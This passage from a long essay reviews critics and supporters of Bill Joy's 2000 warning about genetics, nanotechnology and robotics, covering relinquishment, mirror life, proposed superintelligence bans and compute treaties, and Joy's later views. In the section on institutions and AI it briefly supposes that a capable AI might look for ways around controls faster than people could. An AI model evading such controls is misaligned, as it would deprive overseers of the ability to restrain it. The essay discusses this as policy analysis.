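Kurzweil (2000) answered Joy in Interactive Week that October and made his case again in Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine. He accepted that the dangers were real and that relinquishment "at the right level" was part of the answer. But he rejected giving up broad fields, and asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that society was canceling all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the technology.

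Joy hadn't proposed that. But the question is harder for him than it looks, because he had said that useful and dangerous work overlap. Researchers who learn to use a modified virus to carry a healthy gene into a patient's cells also learn something about making viruses more infectious. Where the overlap is large, people have to either give up the cure or accept the danger.

Kurzweil also warned that a broad ban would push research underground, where "less responsible practitioners," such as terrorists, would have all the expertise. This seems wrong about terrorists, because the studies of tacit knowledge suggest that people who must hide learn slowly. An underground group cut off from a large scientific community would probably achieve less than that community would have. The warning seems more plausible for governments. Biopreparat's staff worked in secret for years with state money and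 could still read everyone else's published research.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil added that a government would need totalitarian powers to enforce a broad ban. Yet his own policy also requires surveillance. In *Communications of the ACM*, he listed computer-assisted police monitoring among the necessary protections and pointed out that intelligence agencies were already scanning telephone calls for particular words. A narrow ban would allow more research than a broad one, but it may require more intrusive inspection. To enforce a ban on all engineering of viruses, an inspector only has to find out whether a laboratory does it. If the ban covers only making viruses deadlier, the inspector has to read the laboratory's plans and understand its experiments.

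Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defenses can work. People had once feared that they would destroy computer networks, but protective software had kept the damage to a small fraction of the benefits of computing. He expected the objection that computer viruses don't kill anyone, but he thought this strengthened his case, because people are more willing to release viruses that don't kill and less serious about defending against them. The argument is clever, but it overlooks that the defenders had thousands of chances to fail and try again, while a society facing a lethal pathogen may get very few.

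Glenn Reynolds, a law professor on the board of the Foresight Institute, went further and suggested that the problem might be too little technology. He thought dangerous uses of nanotechnology might have the advantage early on, but that people could probably contain them once the field matured. If so, the period before it matures is the most dangerous, and faster development helps only if it benefits defenses more than attacks. Reynolds's argument therefore supports building defenses first more than it supports building everything faster.

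Kurzweil tried to do that in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks. KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil proposes national defense program for genetic, nanotechnology and robotics technologies* (2001) reports that he wanted the program's budget to equal the combined budgets of the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, then roughly $25 billion a year. Four years later, he and Joy jointly called for a Manhattan Project against viruses. Although they had started from opposite positions, by then both supported narrow limits along with large defensive programs.

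### The moral case against stopping

The philosopher Max More co-founded the Extropy Institute, which promoted transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as aging. In the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling."

His practical argument was that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised wealth, health and military power. If only responsible people gave them up, only the hateful and the ambitious would have them. He compared this to unilateral disarmament, and wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster. His ranking of the dangers has not held up well, since he thought genetic engineering insignificant next to nanotechnology and runaway AI. But his point about rivals is the hardest for Joy to answer. Nixon could give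 up biological weapons unilaterally because he had another deterrent, while a country that gave up advanced AI alone might have none.

More objected on moral grounds that Joy counted only sudden deaths. People already die one at a time from disease and old age, which More called "serial extinction," and new technology might save them. He also compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of an infinite loss justifies belief in God however weak the evidence. The comparison is unfair if the risk is anywhere near the figures Joy cites, because a 30 percent chance of disaster justifies caution even if the loss is finite.

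More's moral argument is strong against permanent relinquishment but fairly weak against a short pause. About 60 million people die each year, a little under 1 percent of everyone alive. Even if the new technologies would prevent every death, the assumption most favorable to More, a one-year delay would be worthwhile for people alive today if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Under a permanent ban, everyone alive today would eventually die, and some might prefer a 30 percent risk of extinction to that. Including people not yet born favors caution again, because they would lose everything in an extinction and gain much less from haste.

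More also made an argument that doesn't depend on these numbers. He wrote that even if relinquishment improved humanity's odds of survival, it might not be the right choice for those who value the free search for knowledge and the effort to surpass human limits. Someone may reasonably risk his own life for such things, but extinction would also kill billions of people who never agreed to the risk, and it would end the search for knowledge too.

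The physicist Freeman Dyson objected on grounds of liberty. Joy had quoted him twice in his essay, on the "technical arrogance" of weapons scientists and on the bombing of Hiroshima, which Dyson thought had happened because nobody had the courage or foresight to say no. Dyson answered Joy in The New York Review of Books in February 2003, in an essay that also reviewed Michael Crichton's *Prey*. Kurzweil Library's web notice *The Future Needs Us!* (2003) described Dyson's essay as a libertarian response.

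Dyson borrowed his argument from *Areopagitica*, John Milton's 1644 pamphlet against the licensing of books. Milton admitted that books could do great harm and accepted that the authorities might punish a harmful one after publication. But he opposed suppressing books beforehand, because censors would stop good ones along with bad ones. Dyson thought the same caution should apply to stopping research in advance.

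Censors and regulators do make this kind of mistake, and nobody notices the discoveries that a ban prevents. But punishment afterwards is useful only if the harm is limited and someone is left to punish, as is the case with almost any book. Joy was concerned with things that might spread and could not be recalled, so Dyson's objection applies fully only to research that doesn't carry that risk.

### Mirror life

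In December 2024, thirty-eight scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror life. Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems, and the viruses and other microbes that prey on bacteria, recognize their targets largely by shape, so they might not recognize a mirror bacterium. It could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through soil and water with little to stop it.

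The scientists thought building a mirror cell would take at least another decade. They recommended that nobody try unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders not pay for attempts. Some of them had hoped to make one themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working toward one and stopped.

This is close to what Joy asked for, although the resemblance doesn't show that he influenced it. The danger comes from self-replication, which an accident could be enough to start, and Drexler's warning about tough artificial bacteria, which Joy quoted, describes this danger rather well. Premise 5 is also most plausible here, because even if hospitals found drugs that kill mirror bacteria in a patient, nobody could treat every forest and ocean.

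The scientists also acted before anyone knew how to make a mirror cell, and relinquishment can work against individuals only while that knowledge is missing. The sacrifice they asked for was small, since no army or company was counting on a mirror cell. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell.

Even so, researchers disagree about where to stop. A mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins, could make drug research much easier but would also be a large step toward a living mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who has built mirror-image enzymes, has defended research on the molecules and thinks the cell is a long way off. Fine-grained relinquishment always requires drawing a line like this, and a strict line most affects the researchers whose work is closest to it.

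### Bans on superintelligence

AI is a much harder case, because companies have already invested hundreds of billions of dollars and governments see it as a source of military power. McGinnis argued in 2010 that bans on human-level AI were "certain to be ineffective." He wrote that the same research serves civilian and military purposes and that a country could easily hide it, so no government would trust the others to obey a ban. He preferred to help safe AI develop faster than dangerous AI, which is a version of building defenses first.

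McGinnis was right about rivalry but only partly right that AI research can be hidden. In 2010 it needed little more than ordinary computers. Inspectors could now find work on the largest models, because it requires tens of thousands of special chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centers that use as much electricity as a city.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at essentially all intellectual work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported developing it. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who did most to develop neural networks. The proposal lies somewhere between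 a pause and relinquishment, because it states conditions for lifting the ban but would make it permanent if scientists never agreed.

That November, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another nonprofit, drafted a treaty that spelled out what enforcement would require. It would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations and require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s. At a realistic 40 percent of their rated speed, sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the limit, so a small hidden group of chips couldn't easily exceed it.

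That protection weakens as methods improve. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for five years, the same sixteen chips could produce an equally capable model in about ten days. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, so it would limit what people may find out, as Joy's proposal did. McGinnis's objection still holds for this research, because a new training method may be a few pages of mathematics, which is harder to track than chips.

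In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. As Reason reported that November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Reason objected that it would criminalize AI that people already use. Officials may not be able to act before superintelligence exists unless the law also forbids the steps toward it, but forbidding those steps also forbids useful products.

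Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. Joy narrowed his own proposal in a similar way between the spring and summer of 2000, from limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge to prohibiting a short list of work. Casar's narrower ban would be easier to defend but not necessarily to enforce. Engineers at AI companies already use AI to write software, so Congress would have to decide how much of that help counts as a machine improving itself, and inspectors would have to watch the research closely enough to tell when that happens.

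## The charge that Joy ignored how societies respond

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid thought Joy's forecast left out how societies respond to technology. In their reply, which the Industry Standard ran on April 13, 2000, they agreed that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics all deserved serious thought. But they objected to the way Joy predicted the future from technology alone, which they called tunnel vision and found in optimists and pessimists alike. Governments, courts, markets, professions and protest movements also shape how people use an invention, so a forecast that omits them can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Politicians, for example, are already arguing about how to restrain a superintelligence that nobody has built, though Congress may never pass Casar's ban.

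The charge is fair to about half of Joy's essay. Joy wrote at length about treaties, inspections and professional ethics, and he noticed that the public was turning against unlabeled genetically modified food. But he discussed institutions almost entirely as part of his remedy. In his forecast, companies develop whatever they can sell until scientists decide to stop. He also told Markoff that he doubted anyone could rein in commercial development. But when asked whether a technological species could survive, he answered yes, "but not without additional care," so he didn't think the outcome was fixed.

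### Home reactors, modified corn and robots

Brown and Duguid's main example was nuclear power. In the 1950s futurists expected every house to have its own small nuclear plant, while pessimists expected an apocalypse. Neither happened, and Brown and Duguid credited environmentalists, protesters, worried neighbors, regulators and arms treaties. *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), a longer version of their reply, added that experts in 1974 were still predicting about 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, when the country had about 100.

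The home reactor is a poor example because it would have needed too much shielding to be practical, even without public opposition. The shortage of large plants is a better one, though American utilities were already canceling orders in the mid-1970s, before the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. France had much the same technology and a determined government, and it came to get about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear plants. That contrast is good evidence for Brown and Duguid's argument. Treaties also seem to have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s, and only nine have them now. But governments could limit their spread partly because making them takes rare materials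 and large facilities, and governments would not have that advantage with the technologies Joy feared if premise 4 is right.

Brown and Duguid's clearest example of society responding to a technology was genetically modified crops, and this response didn't require a disaster like the nuclear accidents. In about a year, they wrote, an apparently unstoppable industry had run into protests in the Third World and consumer boycotts, and Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds. The longer version includes StarLink, an engineered corn whose maker, Aventis CropScience, earned less than $1 million from licensing it and had to spend hundreds of millions dealing with contaminated crops.

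The later history is more mixed. American farmers now plant engineered varieties on more than 90 percent of their corn and soybean land, while European farmers plant hardly any. Societies clearly did influence the technology, but in different directions. They also didn't single out the most dangerous products. For more than twenty years, opponents delayed the vitamin A rice that Joy approved of, and in 2024 a Philippine court stopped farmers from growing it commercially. StarLink is also awkward for Brown and Duguid, because regulators had approved it only for animal feed and it still turned up in taco shells. And shoppers can put pressure on a company by boycotting it, but not on someone who makes a virus to kill people.

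Brown and Duguid said little about society when they discussed nanotechnology. They had worked with Drexler and Merkle at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. They thought simulations had proved molecular devices possible in theory, but pointed out that nobody had a practical way to build them. They sensibly advised planners to consult the public early, but their reason for staying calm was that the technology was decades away.

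Brown and Duguid made the same kind of argument about robots, and it has aged badly. They wrote that robots couldn't learn in any significant way and that computer scientists were about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's common sense and command of language. In 2001 they were "still waiting" for software that could process natural language. They thought robots would be no threat until they could enter a debate, take a class, survive a committee meeting or pass a law. AI systems can now enter a debate, and hold conversations that would have astonished readers in 2000. Brown and Duguid assumed that the weaknesses of the machines of their day would last for a long time, so they too were forecasting from technology alone.

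Brown and Duguid were more persuasive when they said that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million," meaning that futurists assume all the later steps are easy once someone has taken the first. Joy does this when he calls it a small step from one intelligent robot to a robot species. For years, futurists had also predicted that cheap communication would let people leave big organizations and work for themselves. Brown and Duguid checked this against official statistics. From 1994 to 1999, when millions of Americans first went online, the number of self-employed people outside farming fell, for the first time in any five-year period since 1960. Large numbers of office workers began working from home only when a pandemic forced them to in 2020, long after the technology was ready.

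Brown and Duguid offered the Y2K computer bug and epidemics as examples of society protecting itself. Programmers did fix the Y2K bug in time, but they knew what the fault was and exactly when it would take effect, and the owners of the computers had a strong reason to pay for repairs. Some countries that spent much less also had few failures, so nobody knows how large a disaster the work prevented. Epidemics are closer to what Joy feared, and Covid-19 severely tested the claim that society responds to the unexpected. Vaccines were developed quickly, but the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

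Finally, Brown and Duguid compared Joy to Thomas Malthus, who predicted around 1800 that population would outgrow the food supply, and to H. G. Wells, who thought a century later that technology was outrunning society. They claimed, without offering evidence, that both men had helped prevent the futures they predicted, because people who hear a warning can act on it. Farmers' higher yields had much more to do with fertilizer and plant breeding than with fear of Malthus. The physicist Leo Szilard did act on Wells's warning. He read Wells's novel about atomic bombs in 1932, thought of a nuclear chain reaction the following year, and kept his patent on it secret because Wells had shown him what it might lead to. But he later drafted the letter that Einstein sent to Roosevelt, which helped start the American bomb project.

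If Brown and Duguid are right about warnings, Joy's essay was part of the process they said he had ignored. They acknowledged this, and thought people should be grateful to him for warning of possible trouble. In 2001 they worried that his gloom might be "unintentionally disarming" society, since the remedy he emphasized, scientists refusing to do dangerous work, looked so weak beside the threat.

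### Earlier false alarms

Nathan Myhrvold, a physicist on leave from his post as Microsoft's chief technology officer, had a simpler reason to discount the essay. He told Markoff that people had always made apocalyptic predictions because change frightens them. He said they usually described the next generation of technology as "really different and really scary."

Thirteen years later, Myhrvold himself raised an alarm in *Strategic Terrorism* (2013), which called for the United States to take the threat of mass killing by small groups much more seriously. Fortune's *From technology executive to counterterrorism expert* (2013) quotes him on the "novelty of our present situation," in which a handful of people, perhaps even one, could kill millions or billions. This is very close to Joy's premise 4. His change of mind doesn't mean he was wrong in 2000, but it suggests he no longer thought a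 history of false alarms was enough to dismiss a new one.

Joy had expected to hear that his worries were "nothing new," but the people he answers in the essay had a somewhat different complaint, that experts had already written about all this and universities were full of bioethicists who studied it. Joy replied that knowing about a danger is no reason not to act on it, and that he didn't know where these people hid their fear. This is a good answer to anyone who treats study as a substitute for action, but it doesn't address Myhrvold's claim that the alarms kept turning out to be wrong.

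Joy's reply to this charge has to be drawn from other parts of his essay. He argues that self-replication makes GNR different from earlier technologies. He also recalls Churchill's joke that Americans always do the right thing after trying every alternative, and warns that with GNR it may be too late by then.

Past false alarms are still evidence, and their weight can be estimated. If someone starts with no idea how often such alarms are true and then sees n of them prove false, a standard rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next one is true. The last column multiplies that chance by the world's population in 2000, about six billion.

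| Earlier false alarms | Chance that the next one is true | Average expected deaths if it predicts extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 percent | 500 million |
| 100 | 1 percent | 60 million |
| 1,000 | 0.1 percent | 6 million |

A long record of failure should therefore make people much more skeptical, but it can't by itself justify ignoring a warning about extinction. The rule also treats all alarms alike, though most of the earlier ones concerned things like trains and telephones, which had no obvious way to kill everyone, and so are weak evidence about an engineered disease. But anyone can invent a story about extinction, and people can't take precautions against every one. They have to examine how the harm would happen, as critics and defenders did when they disputed Joy's individual premises.

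The record of past alarms is also skewed, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count that alarm as true. Smaller disasters leave witnesses, so a lack of them is better evidence of safety than the fact that humanity is still here. If engineered organisms were likely to kill billions of people, we would expect some of them to have killed thousands by now. No confirmed case exists, which is some comfort.

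Some alarms also look false because people acted on them. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut their use. The case supports Brown and Duguid, but the agreement came two years after scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and societies are usually better at responding to damage they can see. Joy's critics had a strong argument about dangers that do limited harm first and leave time to act, as nuclear power did, but Joy's argument was stronger for dangers that might not give that warning.

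### Postrel, Gilder and Vigilante

Virginia Postrel, an editor at *Reason* who wrote *The Future and Its Enemies*, thought Joy had forgotten politics altogether. She focused on his remark that the future would be much less dangerous "if we could agree, as a species, what we wanted." Six billion people with their own plans can't agree on that, she wrote, so Joy had no way of knowing what they should give up. She also found him inconsistent, because he emphasized that technologies have unintended consequences but wrote as if a plan to restrict them would have only the consequences he wanted.

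Postrel drew the opposite conclusion from the same lack of agreement. She argued that if people can't foresee or eliminate every hazard, they need to learn as much as possible and have many ways to recover, which she called "a portfolio of resilient responses." She pointed out that when the United States gave up biological weapons, it kept its Centers for Disease Control and continued to vaccinate soldiers.

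This is the most useful part of her article, and it improves on Brown and Duguid because she says what society should do, not just that it will do something. Its limitation is that people can recover only from disasters that leave survivors. Some of the knowledge she wanted would also help attackers, so the case for learning as much as possible is stronger for disease monitoring than for ways to make viruses more contagious. She was less careful when she described Joy's essay as "a call for a static world." He questioned whether endless growth makes people happy, but he also praised the Industrial Revolution and didn't ask anyone to undo it.

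George Gilder, whose conference had brought Joy and Kurzweil together, and Richard Vigilante attacked the essay in The American Spectator in 2001 as a new rationale for state control. Governments could use it that way, especially since Joy never listed what he wanted to forbid and a vague ban gives officials a lot of discretion. Gilder and Vigilante's argument is a reason to write narrow laws, but it doesn't refute Joy's estimate of the danger, because whether a disease could spread out of control doesn't depend on who would gain politically from the fear of it.

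### Supporters and the Luddite label

Not everyone who loved technology disliked the essay. On the day Markoff's article appeared, Smith (2000) wrote in *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, a post to an online discussion group of technological optimists called the Extropians, of expecting another shallow, happy Wired article and being surprised to find it very thoughtful. The Foresight Institute preferred Postrel's answer, which it called concise and well informed in *Postrel responds to Bill Joy*. It regretted that the answer wouldn't get a tenth of the coverage Joy had.

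Critics often called Joy a Luddite. Brown and Duguid did not, and pointed out that Einstein and Oppenheimer had also warned about their own field. The label is less insulting than its users suppose. The original Luddites were mostly skilled textile workers who broke machines that employers were using to cut wages, and they often left others alone. They are also an example of a failed social response to technology. In 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent thousands of troops against them. Brown and Duguid list governments and social movements among the forces that shape technology, but these can oppose each other, and the side that wants to slow technology down can lose.

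Joy's most eminent ally was Martin Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal. In *Our Final Hour* (2003), Rees gave present civilization no better than even odds of surviving the century, and like Joy he worried about small groups with biological skills. But he doubted that governments could enforce a worldwide ban on a line of research. He also predicted that a biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties in a single event by the end of 2020. Whether he was right depends on whether the Covid-19 virus came from a laboratory, which nobody has established.

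The philosopher Nick Bostrom cited Joy in "Existential Risks" (2002), the paper that gave the study of such dangers its usual name. He defined an existential risk as one that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He argued that people had learned to manage other dangers by trial and error, and that their institutions and habits came from that experience, but that an existential risk allows no second trial. This is a much more precise answer to Brown and Duguid than anything in Joy's essay. Bostrom grants that societies respond well to many dangers, but explains why this one might be an exception.

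Bostrom thought that people probably couldn't prevent a technology with great commercial value. Instead of adopting Joy's remedy, he proposed that they try to slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them. Later writers on existential risk mostly followed him, so they shared Joy's alarm much more than they supported his policy.

In 2001, Joy thought the technology industry had barely responded to his essay. It had drawn many replies, but most came from writers, academics and researchers. No large company is known to have changed its research because of the essay.

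### Later verdicts

Wired returned to the essay several times. In 2003 Reiss called it "a Cassandra cry," though in the myth Cassandra was right and nobody believed her. For the magazine's fifteenth anniversary in 2008, Lucas Graves reported that the three technologies had not come close to what Joy's scenario required. This was true, but Joy had given 2030 as the date for human-level machines and about 2020 for assemblers, so eight years wasn't long enough to test his predictions.

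In 2024, with more evidence available, the economics writer James Pethokoukis concluded in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later* that Joy's essay was not prescient. He called Joy's nanomachines a science fiction cliché and thought gene editing looked more promising than frightening. He wrote that AI had only recently become powerful enough for a serious debate about whether the future will need people, "at least as workers." He was right about nanomachines, but his remark about AI understates how well Joy did, since a forecast for 2030 should not look relevant until the 2020s.

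Pethokoukis also treats the essay as the symbolic end of 1990s optimism and thinks it may have helped keep money away from Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, though the chronology allows it only a minor part in that. But he also asks what is lost when people heed a false alarm. He quotes Eli Dourado's estimate that if nanotechnology had even a 1 percent chance of doubling the world's output, getting it a year sooner would be worth about a trillion dollars. The arithmetic is fair, since annual world output is roughly $100 trillion. The same reasoning also supports Joy, because a 1 percent chance of losing everything would justify spending at least as much on safety.

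Pethokoukis, Brown and Duguid, and Joy disagree about what warnings do. Pethokoukis thinks frightening pictures of the future slow progress, while Brown and Duguid thought warnings helped society correct its course. Joy saw people read his warning and carry on as before. For AI, his view seems to have been the closest to the truth until recently. In an introduction to Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), John Brockman, the editor of Edge, called Joy's essay "highly influential" but also wrote that these topics were "back on the table again," which suggests that people had set them aside for some years.

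### Institutions and AI in 2026

Lanier was by then making a social argument of his own. He imagined cheap, 3-D-printed drones that fly around killing people, sent out either by teenagers or terrorists, or by an AI program. He thought the difference hardly mattered because society would have to control the drones either way, and he accused technologists of dwelling on AI to avoid that uncomfortable political problem. This is good advice about drones, but it works less well for an attack carried out entirely through software, which needs no special device that anyone could ban. A capable AI might also look for ways around the controls faster than teenagers could.

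The closest modern counterpart to Brown and Duguid's argument is the work of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they write that utopian and dystopian views of AI both tend to treat it as something like a separate species. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they expect its effects to be very large.

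In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani founded a nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, to study how institutions should adapt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on what the machines can do. They criticize both people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, including some of the AI industry's harshest opponents, and people who treat today's institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. In medicine, for instance, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask how to make testing faster rather than accept the delay.

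This is a better argument than the one from 2000, because it doesn't depend on AI staying weak. Brown and Duguid argued that society would respond, but also that robots couldn't learn, and when the second claim failed, readers had reason to doubt the first. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly. They also make a technical claim, that AI is much worse at open-ended work than at tasks whose answers are easy to check, and they report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. But they plan to repeat such tests regularly with better models, so they should find out if the claim stops being true.

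Their argument against Joy is strongest on premise 2. If hospitals, courts and companies adopt AI slowly, people have more time to notice that they are losing influence and respond. Competition may shorten that time, as Kulveit and colleagues argued.

It is much weaker on premise 4. A drug company has to wait for clinical trials, but an attacker doesn't need a license, customers or a regulator's approval. The institutions that slow useful work may therefore delay defenders more than attackers. The rise in AI-assisted hacking in the autumn of 2026 took only about three months. Kapoor and colleagues seem to recognize this, because they expect powerful models to remain widely available and don't rely on keeping them out of the wrong hands. They propose resilience instead, which they call the most neglected defense. They therefore accept much of premise 4 but reject premise 5. The British finding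 that ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of those attacks supports them, at least for software.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture that July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity," such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, because he doubts that any single laboratory advance would suddenly put everyone out of work. Joy's robot species would be such a discontinuity, because it would build better versions of itself. Institutions could still prepare for it, but only before it happened.

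## What Joy said and did after 2000

Joy spent about three years trying to write a book on how people should prepare for the technologies he feared, but he never published it. He then became a venture capitalist and invested in new materials, clean energy and defenses against disease. During these years, he changed his mind about which danger to emphasize and what to do about it.

| Period | Danger he stressed | What he proposed or did |
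|---|---|---|
| Spring 2000 | Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together | Give up the dangerous research |
| Late 2000 and 2001 | Ordinary projects that go wrong, especially in biology | Proceed with extreme caution and create new institutions |
| 2003 | Rogue individuals, epidemics and computer viruses | Have scientists police themselves and make companies pay for the risks they create |
| 2006 | A pandemic started by a small group | Restrict some information, require insurance and build defenses |
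| 2011 | Climate change | Invest in clean energy |
| 2017 | Genetic technology, and to some extent AI | Invent useful things |

### Slowing down

In April 2000, Salon (2000) described Joy as wanting people to slow the technological race and rein in the three technologies, which is milder than giving up research. Joy gave a reason for slowing down in an interview with Walker later that year. He said technology was evolving about a thousand times as fast as culture, so people couldn't make collective decisions quickly enough to direct it. He didn't explain where the figure came from. If it is roughly right, slowing down won't be enough, because technology developing at half the speed would still evolve about 500 times as fast as culture. His argument therefore depends less on the pace of research than on the new institutions he said people would have to create.

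Joy also told Walker that the new technologies were a "more dire" problem than damage to the environment. He said that environmental harm builds up from many people's reasonable behavior, while a single person could use GNR to threaten the whole world.

Early in 2001, Joy spoke to about 200 people in the basement hall of a cathedral. According to a newspaper report that Greg A reposted to an online discussion list, he gave two new examples of the danger, both from biology. Russian scientists had combined anthrax with a soil bacterium to make a form that resisted vaccines. In Australia, researchers trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine for mice had accidentally made a virus that killed the mice.

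The Australian case was better evidence than anything the essay said about genetics. The researchers had a harmless purpose and were surprised when their altered mousepox virus killed even many vaccinated mice. This was the kind of accident Joy had told Walker he feared most. But mousepox doesn't infect people, and the researchers found the problem in a laboratory. The case shows that biologists can be wrong about what they are making, but it doesn't show that such a mistake would spread.

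### September 11 and the discussion with Kurzweil

By September 2001 Joy had signed a contract for the book and was writing it in a New York hotel room full of books about plague and nuclear attack. In his TED talk *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, Joy (2006) recalled standing in the streets with everyone else on September 11 and walking out of the city the next morning. He said the attack didn't really surprise him, except that it happened "then and there." He told Huang that Sun had a floor in one of the buildings that fell and that a friend of his was on one of the planes.

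Joy took the September 11 attack as a warning about what small groups can do. It shows that some people want to kill thousands of strangers and can organize to do it, as premise 4 requires. But it is little evidence of what knowledge alone makes possible, since the hijackers also had money, flight training and the planes they seized. Joy partly acknowledged this when he called the attack a collision between two early twentieth-century technologies, the airplane and the skyscraper.

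On December 7, 2001, Joy and Kurzweil recorded a television discussion, the Hoover Institution's *Future Shock* (2001). One of its questions was whether people should embrace a future of superhuman machines or try to stop it. The choice didn't fit either man's views very well, because Joy didn't want to stop all technology and Kurzweil shared some of his worries. Kurzweil had written that January that he shared Joy's concerns about self-replication, and in November he had proposed a huge program of defenses.

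Kurzweil summarized their disagreement in a talk on the website of the American Foundation for the Blind. In his paraphrase, Joy isn't against technology but thinks people should keep the good technologies and not develop the dangerous ones. This is a fairer account of Joy's view than Kurzweil's earlier suggestion that relinquishment would mean canceling all bioengineered treatments. Kurzweil replied that a bioterrorist could use the same knowledge, and even the same laboratory, as a scientist looking for a cure for cancer. That is a strong argument against banning general methods but a weaker one against banning particular products, because scientists who have the tools to make a virus deadlier can still decide not to.

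### The two manuscripts

Joy left Sun in September 2003. *Sun Microsystems' Co-Founder and Chief Scientist Resigns* (2003) quotes him as saying that the book was "in remission" and that he had no manuscript he was pleased with. He wanted to go back to writing software alone, as he had at Berkeley.

The day after he resigned, Joy spent three hours talking to Brent Schlender of Fortune. In the published interview, *Joy After Sun* (Joy and Schlender, 2003), he divided his career into six phases and counted the aftermath of the essay as the last. He had come to see the essay as "public service or public penance," but he was tired of arguing against beliefs that people held because those beliefs made them happy. He asked what good Orson Welles had done by frightening people with *War of the Worlds*, the 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. The comparison is odd, because the invasion was fictional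 and Joy thought his danger was real. He seems to have still believed his warning but doubted that frightening people did any good. The following week he was still discussing the promise and peril of technology, this time on a radio program, WBUR's *The Future of Technology* (2003).

Joy told Schlender that he had first planned the book as a warning, but that September 11, SARS and mad cow disease had since served as that warning. He now wanted to use it to tell people what to do. He thought humanity could no longer "let the future just happen" and had to steer toward the less dangerous possibilities. But that would mean managing markets, international politics and human behavior, which he called inconceivable, and he admitted he had no good answer.

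Joy's one idea was to make prices reflect true costs. He called regulation a clumsy kind of design because rules that prevent bad things also build in assumptions about what is possible and can block better solutions. He argued that companies would find ways to emit less if they had to pay for the damage their greenhouse gases caused. Charging for damage works fairly well for carbon dioxide, because every ton does about the same harm wherever it comes from and officials can estimate how much a power station emits. But a dangerous experiment does society no harm until it goes wrong, so there is no ongoing damage to charge for.

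### "I stand by everything I wrote"

Spencer Reiss interviewed Joy for the December 2003 issue of Wired. Joy told Reiss that he stood by everything in the essay, though the title was Wired's. He said the criticism had not really affected him and that very little of it was "well-considered." The most interesting critics, he said, had concentrated on what people needed to do.

Reiss pointed out that Joy hadn't written about that. Joy agreed, and said the essay "wouldn't have been as striking" if he had proposed a set of solutions. He added that he had published a short list of suggestions in the Washington Post soon afterwards and wished it had received more attention. His answer is surprising, because he had called relinquishment the only realistic course. Perhaps he no longer counted relinquishment as a solution because he hadn't worked out how to do it, or perhaps he had left out the practical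 details for effect. Either way, he was conceding that premise 6 was the unfinished part of the argument.

Joy was also unfair to his critics, since he had come closer to some of their views. He told Reiss that people should do whatever they could to give "the good guys a head start," which is close to what Kurzweil and Freitas had recommended in 2000.

By this time Joy had written two complete manuscripts. He withheld the first, a "wake-up call," because he thought people had already woken up. He didn't publish the second either, because its prescriptions didn't satisfy him and, he said, nobody gets "two shots at something like this." The essay therefore remained his only full statement of the case, and it lacked the account of enforcement that it most needed.

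The interview shows why that account was so hard to write. Joy wanted scientists to police themselves rather than have the government control dangerous research. He said that centralized strategies don't work, and gave the example of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge amounts of personal data for signs of terrorism. When Reiss asked what would make scientists accept being told what to do, he answered, "Catastrophe." On that view, scientists would accept the controls only after the kind of disaster the controls were meant to prevent. Joy also doubted that even a major accident would start the discussion he wanted.

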